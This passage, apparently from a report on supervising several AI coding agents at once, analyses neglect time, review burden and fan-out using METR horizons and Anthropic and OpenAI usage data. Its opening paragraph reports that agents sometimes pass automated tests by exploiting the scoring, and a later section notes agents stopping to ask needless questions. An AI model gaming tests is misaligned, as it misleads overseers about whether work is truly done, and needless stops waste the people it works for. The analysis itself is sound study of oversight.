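The success rate also overstates safety. METR scores runs automatically, and a program can pass the tests without being acceptable to its maintainers. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cheating. METR has several reviewers to examine suspicious runs, but an operator with six agents usually has only the test results.

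### Tasks that always succeed or always fail

Ord's formula treats the half-life as a property of the agent. An agent should then have the same chance of success on any two tasks of the same length, and repeated runs of a task near its horizon should give a mixture of successes and failures. METR reports a different pattern for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

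Under a single half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, the chance of success on these tasks would be between 40% and 63%, and six independent runs of one task would all end the same way only 3% to 7% of the time. METR saw all six runs end the same way on roughly two thirds of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all systems and task lengths, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs unanimous. If task length alone determined a system's chance of success and runs were independent, the expected share would be about 60%, which is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given system.

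The hazard could still be constant within each task but differ between tasks. In that case, H no longer describes the agent, and the formula is wrong for tasks shorter or longer than the horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It succeeds on about 50% of five-hour tasks, so its horizon is about 5 hours. The formula then predicts 87% success on one-hour tasks and 6% on twenty-hour tasks, but the true rates are 75% and 44%. It overestimates success on short tasks, where an operator would think it safe to leave the agent alone.

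Suppose that tasks near the horizon divide equally into those the agent always solves, those it never solves and those it sometimes solves, as GPT-5's roughly did, and that it succeeds half the time on the last group. A first run then has a 1/2 chance of success. If it fails, the task is probably one the agent never solves, and an unchanged second run has only a 1/6 chance. If it succeeds, a second run has a 5/6 chance. If a single half-life applied to all the tasks, the second run would have a 1/2 chance either way. An agent's record on closely similar tasks is therefore a better guide than task length, and restarting a failed run unchanged is usually a waste.

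It also means that no single waiting time suits all tasks of one length. Checking at 49 minutes, or at any point before the agent finishes, wastes the operator's attention if the agent reliably solves that kind of task. If the agent never solves it, 49 minutes is far too long, because all of the work may be lost and the operator would have done better to divide the task differently or do it by hand. The 90% figure averages over both kinds of task, and an operator gains more from telling them apart beforehand than from calculating the interval precisely.

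### When in a run to check

For tasks an agent might either complete or fail, the best time to check depends on how the hazard changes during the run. If the hazard is constant, a run that has gone well for an hour is as likely to go wrong in the next ten minutes as it was in the first ten, so evenly spaced checks make sense. If the hazard falls, because an agent that has found a good approach tends to keep to it, the operator should do most of the checking early. If it rises, because small errors build on one another, checks should become more frequent over time.

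Several analysts have tried to infer from the horizon curve how an agent's hazard, or rate of failure, changes during a task. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on, because success falls more slowly among long tasks than a constant half-life predicts. Zhao proves that the curve cannot show this. If the agent's half-life is 1 hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half, success drops from 100% to 75% over the first hour of task length but only from 50% to 49% between five and six hours. The curve flattens even though the hazard is constant on every task, because the long tasks that the agent still solves are almost all ones with the 100-hour half-life.

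Repeated runs of the same task can show how the hazard changes during a run. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long, so the chance that both runs of a two-hour task succeed should equal the chance that one run of a four-hour task succeeds. More generally, Zhao shows that two runs of a task of length t both succeed as often as one run of a task of length 2^(1/k) × t, where k is 1 if the hazard is constant, less than 1 if it falls and more than 1 if it rises. With k = 2, the equivalent task is only 1.4 times as long.

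Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the estimates of 1/k lay between 0.24 and 0.43, and every confidence interval was below 1, which indicates a rising hazard. These estimates compare only runs launched at different times, to keep a shared technical fault from making runs agree. Results from the newer release are less clear. Three of the five models that allow the same comparison had intervals below 1, but none of ten models did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks with measured human times. No interval in the main analyses of either release indicated a falling hazard.

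This result is weak support for a rising hazard. The risk of failing a task grows faster than in proportion to the time the task takes a human. Errors that compound during a run would cause this, but so would longer tasks being harder from the first minute. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhao suggests giving agents progressively longer portions of one task, with repeated runs of each.

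For now, an hour of apparently good progress is not a reason to stop checking an agent. Different evidence supports checking early. Gulati and colleagues found that clarifying the goal helps only near the start of a run. Checking early whether the agent has understood the request catches a mistake while it is easy to correct, even if most of the risk comes later.

### Rarer interventions may take longer

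Even if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, operators delegate longer tasks to match, and neglect times double too, fan-out might not grow, because interaction times might also lengthen. Kwa argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs a person half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

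In the earlier example with 6-minute interactions, doubling neglect time to an hour raised fan-out from six to eleven. If each interaction takes 9 minutes instead, because the operator has twice as much work to understand before answering, fan-out is seven after rounding down. At 12 minutes, fan-out is back to six, so the operator would be interrupted half as often but would supervise no more agents than before.

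Horizon data cannot show which of these is closest to the truth, because METR's agents work without a person and nobody times an intervention. Kwa suggests estimating how much AI speeds up research by using coding-tool logs or screen recordings to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking when they work on tasks of known length with an AI of known horizon. Those measurements would supply the missing data.

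## How long agents run and how often people step in

Kwa's proposed measurements need logs of people working with agents, and most of those logs belong to the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries of their logs in 2026. The summaries show how long agents run, why they stop and how often they finish a job without help, but they do not include timings of what a person does during an intervention.

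### How long a coding agent runs before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the public API, through which customers' own software calls the Claude models. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it sees API tool calls individually and cannot join them into sessions. Its figures for run length therefore come only from Claude Code.

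The study measures turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, so its duration is a run length. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

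Anthropic notes that this rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. It concludes that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed, and that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The trend is hard to interpret, though, because several things changed at once. Faster models and subagents (helpers that an agent starts to work in parallel) shorten a turn, while harder tasks lengthen it. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February.

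Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's benchmark, and the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic notes, the horizon is in human time and the turn length is in clock time, so the gap between them supports Anthropic's conclusion less than it seems to. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a task of 4 hours 49 minutes in 41 minutes. At that speed, the longest turns were already about as long as a successful run at the horizon. Any unused autonomy would be in the ordinary turns, and a 45-second turn may just mean that the user had a small job.

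A turn is also not always a period of neglect. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. In the remaining sessions, the user may have been watching and approving commands, so a ten-minute turn does not show that they could have looked away for ten minutes. Researchers estimating neglect time from such logs should start with the automatically approved sessions.

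Experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Data from the public interface are consistent with both explanations: a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. (Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none.)

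Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean longer neglect times, because sessions may also have become shorter. The average gap between interventions would have grown from 11 to 18 minutes if sessions had stayed an hour long, but would have remained 11 minutes if they had shrunk from 60 minutes to 37.

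Newer data exist, but researchers do not always define a turn the same way. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code records with productivity data from GitHub. It defines a turn as the consecutive interactions between two human inputs. If a turn is timed until the second input, its length includes any time the agent spent idle, so 12 minutes of work and 28 minutes of idle time would count as a 40-minute turn.

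### Why agents stop and why people stop them

To find out why turns end, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
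| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear or partial request meant | 13% | They could manage alone from there | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, by hand | 7% |
| To get permission before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

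An agent without a password may be unable to continue, but one that stops to offer two approaches could often have picked one and carried on. Some of the stops in the largest group therefore probably took more attention than they saved. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops.

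The interruptions are just as mixed. In the last three groups, which make up 19%, the user's own plans ended the run, and the agent's work may have been fine. The 32% in which the user supplied context or corrections are better evidence that the agent needed a person and had not asked. Since users interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, such interruptions occurred in roughly two or three turns in a hundred. That figure includes only the cases a user noticed, and it relies on Claude's sorting, which Anthropic could not check because its privacy rules kept it from reading the users' sessions.

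### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company assessed whether agents succeed at the jobs its own researchers give them. For each session, an AI classifier estimated how long the task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which can shift the success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

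Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-human-hour band involved at least one intervention.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) used an updated method to give success rates for tasks completed without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

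OpenAI cautioned that better agents may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% even if the agents had not improved. An operator therefore needs a separate neglect time for each kind of work, as a robot operator did for each kind of terrain.

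Both reports also give figures for how much the agents run. In mid-August, agents across the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. But that figure counts running time rather than output, so an agent that spends three hours on a misread request adds three hours to the total.

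Runtime gives a rough idea of fan-out. An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is 45.6 hours of runtime. If all of that fell within an eight-hour day, each researcher had 5.7 agents running at once, on average. If agents also ran overnight and the hours were spread over a full 24, the average is 1.9. A typical researcher may be below either figure, because heavy users pull the average up. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

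More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of four or more agents running at once. Their fan-out could still be below four, because fan-out is an average over time and a peak may last only minutes. OpenAI's concurrency counts in September also included subagents, so a researcher who directed one agent that started three subagents counted as running four, although only one of them needed the researcher's attention.

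### Comparing success at work with benchmark horizons

Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models complete half of the benchmark tasks that take a person 27 hours. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of researchers' tasks that take two to four hours. A more exact comparison requires converting OpenAI's success rates for two bands of task length into a horizon. METR's logistic curve has two parameters, so these two rates are just enough to fit it if each band is treated as a single length (2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of the bands' limits).

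| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success without intervention, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without intervention, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon in October is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It had grown 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon barely changed, because the curve became flatter as success on long tasks improved. The 80% row is much less certain than the row above it, because it extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the shorter band.

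Naam's comparison of benchmark extrapolations with company data, mentioned in the previous section, uses the 80% level. He converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR-style horizon. For matching models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's, which he takes from the published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. The corresponding ratios for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that forecast very rapid progress, are 111 and 114.

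Naam's largest ratios compare the companies' data with the best model anywhere as of September 1. The conversion gives that model a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes fitted above, which makes both estimates somewhat more credible.

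The ratio of 133 overstates the gap between METR's measurements and OpenAI's experience. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and the curves in the previous section imply a corresponding 80% horizon of 3.4 to 8.7 hours. That is 17 to 44 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, a range that includes Naam's ratio of 33 for matching models.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that ECI might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Converting an index into hours does add error, but the twelvefold gap at 50% uses no index. A lead for Anthropic could explain part of the gap between OpenAI's and Google's agents and the best model anywhere, but not the ratios for matching models. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check whether its agents do much better at work.

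The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible, and it has more force. A benchmark designer can leave out tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make a bad idea work. If a fifth of delegated tasks of every length were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of them, and the measured 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable the agent was. The 50% horizon would fall much less. The twelvefold gap is therefore stronger evidence than the thirtyfold one, although impossible tasks probably explain part of the twelvefold gap too.

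Interruptions also widen the gap, because OpenAI's rate depends on users' patience as well as on what agents can do alone. METR's agents work with nobody watching, so a slow run can still succeed. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in to save ten minutes, and the task then no longer counts as completed without intervention, even if the agent would have finished it correctly.

OpenAI's rates are still a better starting point than METR's for someone planning to supervise several agents, because they come from jobs that people really delegate. But the task lengths are measured by how long a person would take, so an agent five times as fast would complete a 16-minute task in about three minutes. If Claude Code users face similar odds, they have good reason to keep most turns short, and the median of 45 seconds is weaker evidence of unused autonomy than Anthropic suggests.

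### Estimating a separate rate for each reason

The time between an agent's requests for help accurately measures its neglect time only if every run continues until the agent needs a person and the agent always asks at that moment. In practice, many runs finish before that point, users interrupt others, and agents sometimes ask needlessly or fail to ask when they need help. When several causes can end a run, we observe only the first to occur and can't tell when the others would have occurred. Statisticians call this competing risks.

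The following invented log has ten runs by one agent. Software could record the first three columns, but someone has to read the runs to fill in the last.

| Run | Minutes | How it ended | What a reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Finished | Correct |
| 2 | 6 | Asked | Needed a password |
| 3 | 3 | Finished | Correct |
| 4 | 20 | Interrupted | Had gone wrong at minute 14 |
| 5 | 10 | Asked | The request was unclear |
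| 6 | 2 | Finished | Correct |
| 7 | 30 | Finished | Had gone wrong at minute 10 |
| 8 | 5 | Interrupted | Going well; the operator wanted to test the result |
| 9 | 12 | Finished | Correct |
| 10 | 8 | Asked | The answer was already in the instructions |

The three runs that ended with a question lasted 6, 10 and 8 minutes, so it might seem that the agent asks for help after about 8 minutes. But the other seven runs contain 76 minutes of work without a question, and this calculation ignores them. The better method divides the number of runs that ended for a given reason by the total running time of all the runs:

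rate for a reason = runs that ended for that reason / total running time

The runs total 100 minutes. Five finished, three ended with a question and two with an interruption, so the rates are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 per minute. The agent asks a question about once every 33 minutes of running. The three rates add up to 0.10 per minute, which matches the average run length of 10 minutes.

Separate rates help predict what happens when the operator changes the tasks. Suppose the operator delegates jobs twice as long, so the finishing rate falls to 0.025 per minute, and the other two rates stay the same. The total rate is now 0.075 per minute, and the average run lasts about 13 minutes. Runs are only a third longer because questions and interruptions now end more of them.

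The share of runs that end with a question also rises, from 30% to 40%, although the agent is no more inclined to ask than before. The same effect could explain one of Anthropic's findings. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and questions increased faster than interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can to some extent tell when it is uncertain. That may be right, but complex tasks usually take longer, which gives the agent more time to ask. Measuring questions per minute of running time would show how much of the increase remains after accounting for the length of the runs.

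The log's own rates still do not give the neglect time, which under the working definition ends when the agent stops or begins a costly step. The reviewer's notes change three of the runs:

- Run 4 counts as 14 minutes, because it went wrong then and the operator noticed six minutes later.
- Run 7 counts as 10 minutes, although the log records it as the longest success.
- Run 8 was going well when the operator ended it. It adds 5 minutes of good running but no ending, since nobody knows how long it would have continued. Statisticians call such a run censored.

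The total is now 74 minutes, with nine endings. Dividing 74 by nine gives an average neglect time of 8.2 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the average run and 33 minutes for the time between questions. With 3-minute interactions, a fan-out calculation using these figures would give teams of three, four and twelve agents, respectively.

This method assumes that an interrupted run would have continued like the others. This is reasonable for run 8, which ended because of the operator's plans, but operators often interrupt because they dislike what they see. If a reviewer treats those runs as censored too, the estimate will be too long, because the runs most likely to fail are removed just before they fail. Letting isolated copies of some interrupted runs continue, as suggested earlier, would show how large the error is.

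Dividing by total time also assumes that each rate is constant during a run, which an operator can check by splitting the log. The first five minutes of the ten runs add up to 44 minutes, since some runs ended sooner. The agent asked no questions in that time and three in the remaining 56 minutes, or one every 19 minutes. It seems to ask more as a run goes on, but three questions are very little evidence. Even if the rate is constant, they are compatible with anything from one question every 11 minutes to one every 160, so an operator needs dozens of questions from similar tasks before relying on the estimated rate.

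Users also choose which tasks appear in the log. If they give an agent only small jobs because they don't trust it with large ones, most runs will finish within minutes and the log will contain almost no information about what the agent does after half an hour. No calculation can recover that information, so the operator has to delegate some longer tasks, preferably ones where mistakes are easy to undo.

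### Whether agents ask at the right moments

In the invented log, the agent needed a person four times and asked three questions. Two of the questions were necessary and one was not, and the agent did not ask in the two runs that went wrong. The count of three is close to four only because the needless question partly made up for the two missing ones. An agent that asked three needless questions and did not ask any of the four times it needed a person would have the same escalation rate.

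Two proportions separate these cases: the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, and the share of necessary questions that it asked. Here they are two thirds and one half. If an operator has estimated both from a reviewed sample, the escalation count from a larger log can be corrected:

times a person was needed = questions × share that were necessary / share of necessary questions asked

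For this log the result is 3 × (2/3) / (1/2) = 4. It depends heavily on the second share, the fraction of necessary questions that the agent asked. If that were a quarter instead of a half, the agent would have needed a person eight times. The second share is also harder to estimate than the first. A reviewer can sort necessary questions from unnecessary ones using the log alone, but finding the questions the agent should have asked means reading runs in which nothing seemed to happen.

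Both shares probably vary greatly between models, since Gulati and colleagues found that some models ask too often and others never ask. Neither share measures timing, and a question about the goal may come too late to help if the agent asks it halfway through a run. An operator who reviews a sample of questions should note both when the agent asked each one and when it became useful to ask.

Asking better questions can make an agent easier to supervise without lengthening its neglect time. Suppose one agent stops to ask a necessary question every 10 minutes on average and makes no mistakes, while another never asks and makes a serious mistake every 10 minutes. Both have a neglect time of 10 minutes. The first agent's operator can wait for a notification, but the second's has to guess when to check and then repair the damage. If neglect time were measured as the time between questions, the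 second agent's would appear unlimited.

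## Measuring interaction time: instructing, answering and reviewing

Interaction time, the other term in the fan-out ratio, is the time a coding agent's operator spends writing a request, answering the agent's questions, reviewing its output, and correcting mistakes by editing the code or asking the agent to fix them. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time by mental step, and review falls mostly under context acquisition, the step they expected to limit fan-out.

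Suppose an operator spends 3 minutes writing a request. The agent runs for 20 minutes, asks a question that takes 1 minute to answer, and runs for another 25. The operator reviews the change for 8 minutes, finds a small mistake and spends 2 minutes describing it. The agent fixes it in 5 minutes, and a last check takes 2. In total the agent ran for 50 minutes and the operator spent 16, so

FO = 50/16 + 1 = 4.1

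Averaging over the three runs gives the same result because the number of runs cancels out. But the total has to include all four parts. Counting only the 6 minutes of writing would give a fan-out of 9.3.

### Timing each part

Screen recordings give the most complete record. The coding scheme in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) assigns each moment of a session to exactly one programmer state. Writing a prompt, monitoring the agent, reading its reply and reviewing its changes are separate states, so researchers can add their durations without counting any time twice. The scheme also separates simply viewing code from reviewing it, because a recording doesn't show why someone is looking at a file.

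Labelling recordings by hand is slow. METR labelled 128 videos this way, totalling 143 hours, for its 2025 trial, according to a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

Session logs are easier to collect, but they record messages, not attention. The gap between an agent's question and the reply includes any time before the operator noticed the question. METR (2026) studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message, counting it only once even if the person was active in several sessions. This gives a reasonable estimate of interaction time over a day, but not for a single interaction, because a 20-second answer counts as 10 minutes, and so does a single comment typed after 25 minutes of silent reading.

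Reviewing often happens on a separate website, where a programmer opens a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and someone approves it before it is merged. The site records when the request was opened and when it was merged, but the time between the two can be much longer than the time spent reviewing. If someone opens a request on Friday afternoon, reads it for ten minutes on Monday and then merges it, the recorded interval is almost three days.

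The error can also go the other way. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent closed after a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for those written by people. Codex's changes may have been quick to review, or nobody may have reviewed them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of the agent-written pull requests it examined had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from other agents. Some operators probably read the code in their editor before opening the request, and the timestamps miss that time too.

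*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) distinguishes three measures used at Meta: the time a change spends in review, including waiting; the time reviewers spend on its review page ("eyeball time"); and the total time between publishing and closing. In a randomized trial in late 2024, Meta showed reviewers AI-written fixes for the problems they had pointed out. Eyeball time rose by 6.7% (the text of the paper gives 5.5%), but total time did not change significantly, so publishing and closing times alone would not have revealed the extra work.

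### How many minutes people spend

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR timed experienced developers working on issues in their own projects and randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed. On the 44 issues with usable labelled recordings, developers who were allowed AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

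Those figures describe the tools of early 2025, and METR has since found signs of a speedup. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is larger, because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

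Developers in the second experiment recorded the time they spent on each task, but some had trouble doing so because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Anyone measuring interaction time will face this problem. If a task takes an hour from start to finish and the developer spends 40 minutes of it on other work, the interaction time is 20 minutes, but the developer might report either 20 minutes or the full hour as "time on task".

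In a smaller study, *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), participants took an average of 1 minute 36 seconds to write a prompt for a short task and 2 minutes 30 seconds for a long one, though the difference was not statistically significant. They paused for between a third and a half of that time, which a keystroke log would show as idle.

*Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) timed blind and low-vision programmers during sessions of about an hour. On average, they sent 8.4 prompts, spent 7.5 minutes on them, and spent 11.7 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses. That is about 2.3 minutes of attention per prompt, though sighted programmers may review faster. If an agent runs for 45 seconds, the median turn length in Claude Code, and then needs 2.3 minutes of attention, fan-out is only 1.3, and a second agent would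 be idle most of the time.

Surveys give the larger figures for time spent reviewing colleagues' work. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week, which is 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research that put the share at 10% to 15%. The difference is weak evidence of an increase, because the survey went only to people who had recently commented on code. Better evidence is that 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier.

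Reviewing an agent's code may also take more effort than reviewing a person's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code. Estimating review time from the number of comments could still underestimate it for agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they took, and writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

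People other than the operator do some of the reviewing. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. An operator who sends six agents' changes to colleagues without reading them has a short interaction time and a high fan-out, but that fan-out greatly overstates the team's gain. A researcher estimating how many agents a team can support has to add the colleagues' review time to the operator's interaction time.

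### A limit that longer runs cannot raise

In the simple model, interaction time is constant, so fan-out grows without limit as agents run for longer. But an agent that works for longer usually produces more to review. Suppose interaction time grows with run length T:

IT = a + bT

Here a is the part of interaction time that does not depend on how long the agent runs, such as writing the request, and b is the extra minutes of attention needed per minute of running. An operator can estimate both by timing interactions after runs of different lengths. If the interaction takes 7 minutes after a half-hour run and 16 minutes after a two-hour run, the extra 90 minutes of running required 9 more minutes of attention. So b = 9/90 = 0.1, and a = 7 − (0.1 × 30) = 4 minutes.

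If nothing goes wrong before the agent stops, its neglect time is T, and

FO = 1 + T / (a + bT)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by T gives 1 / (a/T + b). As runs get longer, a/T shrinks toward zero and the fraction approaches 1/b without reaching it. Fan-out therefore stays below 1 + 1/b, which is 11 when b = 0.1.

Ten agents running for an hour produce enough work to fill an hour of the operator's review time. The eleventh is the agent whose work the operator is reviewing, and it is usually idle during the review.

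| Run length | Interaction time | Fan-out | Fan-out if every interaction took 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 min | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 hours | 16 min | 8.5 | 18.1 |
| 8 hours | 52 min | 10.2 | 69.6 |

Making runs sixteen times as long less than doubles fan-out. Half of the possible gain comes by the point where a equals bT, which here is at 40 minutes. Beyond that, review takes up most of each interaction, so writing requests faster helps little.

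The values of a and b in this example are invented, and the straight line is a guess, because none of the studies above measured how review time grows with run length. Review time might grow more slowly than the run, since an hour spent waiting for tests adds nothing to read. It might also grow faster, because a reviewer of a large change has to consider how its parts affect one another. In that case, fan-out would rise to a peak and then fall as runs got longer. For example, adding a term of 0.0004T² to the interaction time gives a peak of 6.6 agents at runs of 100 minutes, and 4.3 agents at 8 hours.

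There is good evidence that code changes are getting larger and that their size is a burden. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 60% said they encountered overly large changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with code from agents.

### Why a faster agent can lower fan-out

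Review time depends on what the agent produced and not on how long it took. Suppose a new model does the two-hour job from the example in 30 minutes. The change is the same, so the interaction still takes 16 minutes, and fan-out drops from 8.5 to

FO = 1 + 30/16 = 2.9

Delegating larger jobs does not restore it. If the faster agent runs for two hours, it produces four times as much to review as the slower one would, so b rises to 0.4 and the limit falls from 11 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood saw a similar drop when they made their robots five times faster.

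At 16 minutes of operator time per task, one person can complete at most 3.75 tasks an hour with either model. The faster model reaches that rate with about three agents instead of nine and finishes each task sooner. Fan-out falls because the operator needs fewer agents to stay fully occupied, so the operator is not worse off. Once review takes up all of the operator's time, faster agents cannot increase the number of reviewed tasks.

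### A company that doubled its output

A company that asks for more code than its people can review has to add reviewers, let changes wait or review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover tool use and 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

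The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little direct effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months, to separate the effect of AI from other changes. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant, so it is more certain that AI raised output than by how much.

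The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

Review did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by reviewing less:

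| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that each reviewer commented on only about 1.1 times as many pull requests as before, although twice as many arrived. The median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if reviewers had already used up their time for careful review, but the figures do not prove that people stopped reading, since an approval without a comment can follow a careful reading.

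This is only partly visible in the company's timestamps. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging, and that figure then improved. For pull requests that received written comments from a person, the corresponding figure rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through careful review.

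Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary. Reverts count only failures that someone noticed, and the researchers had no data on incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

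### How much checking other tools can replace

Supporters of automation would reply that b is not fixed. Tests can check code that a person would otherwise read, summaries can explain it, and reviewing agents can find its bugs. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is already not worth the effort, because it takes as much effort as before while agents leave fewer defects for people to find.

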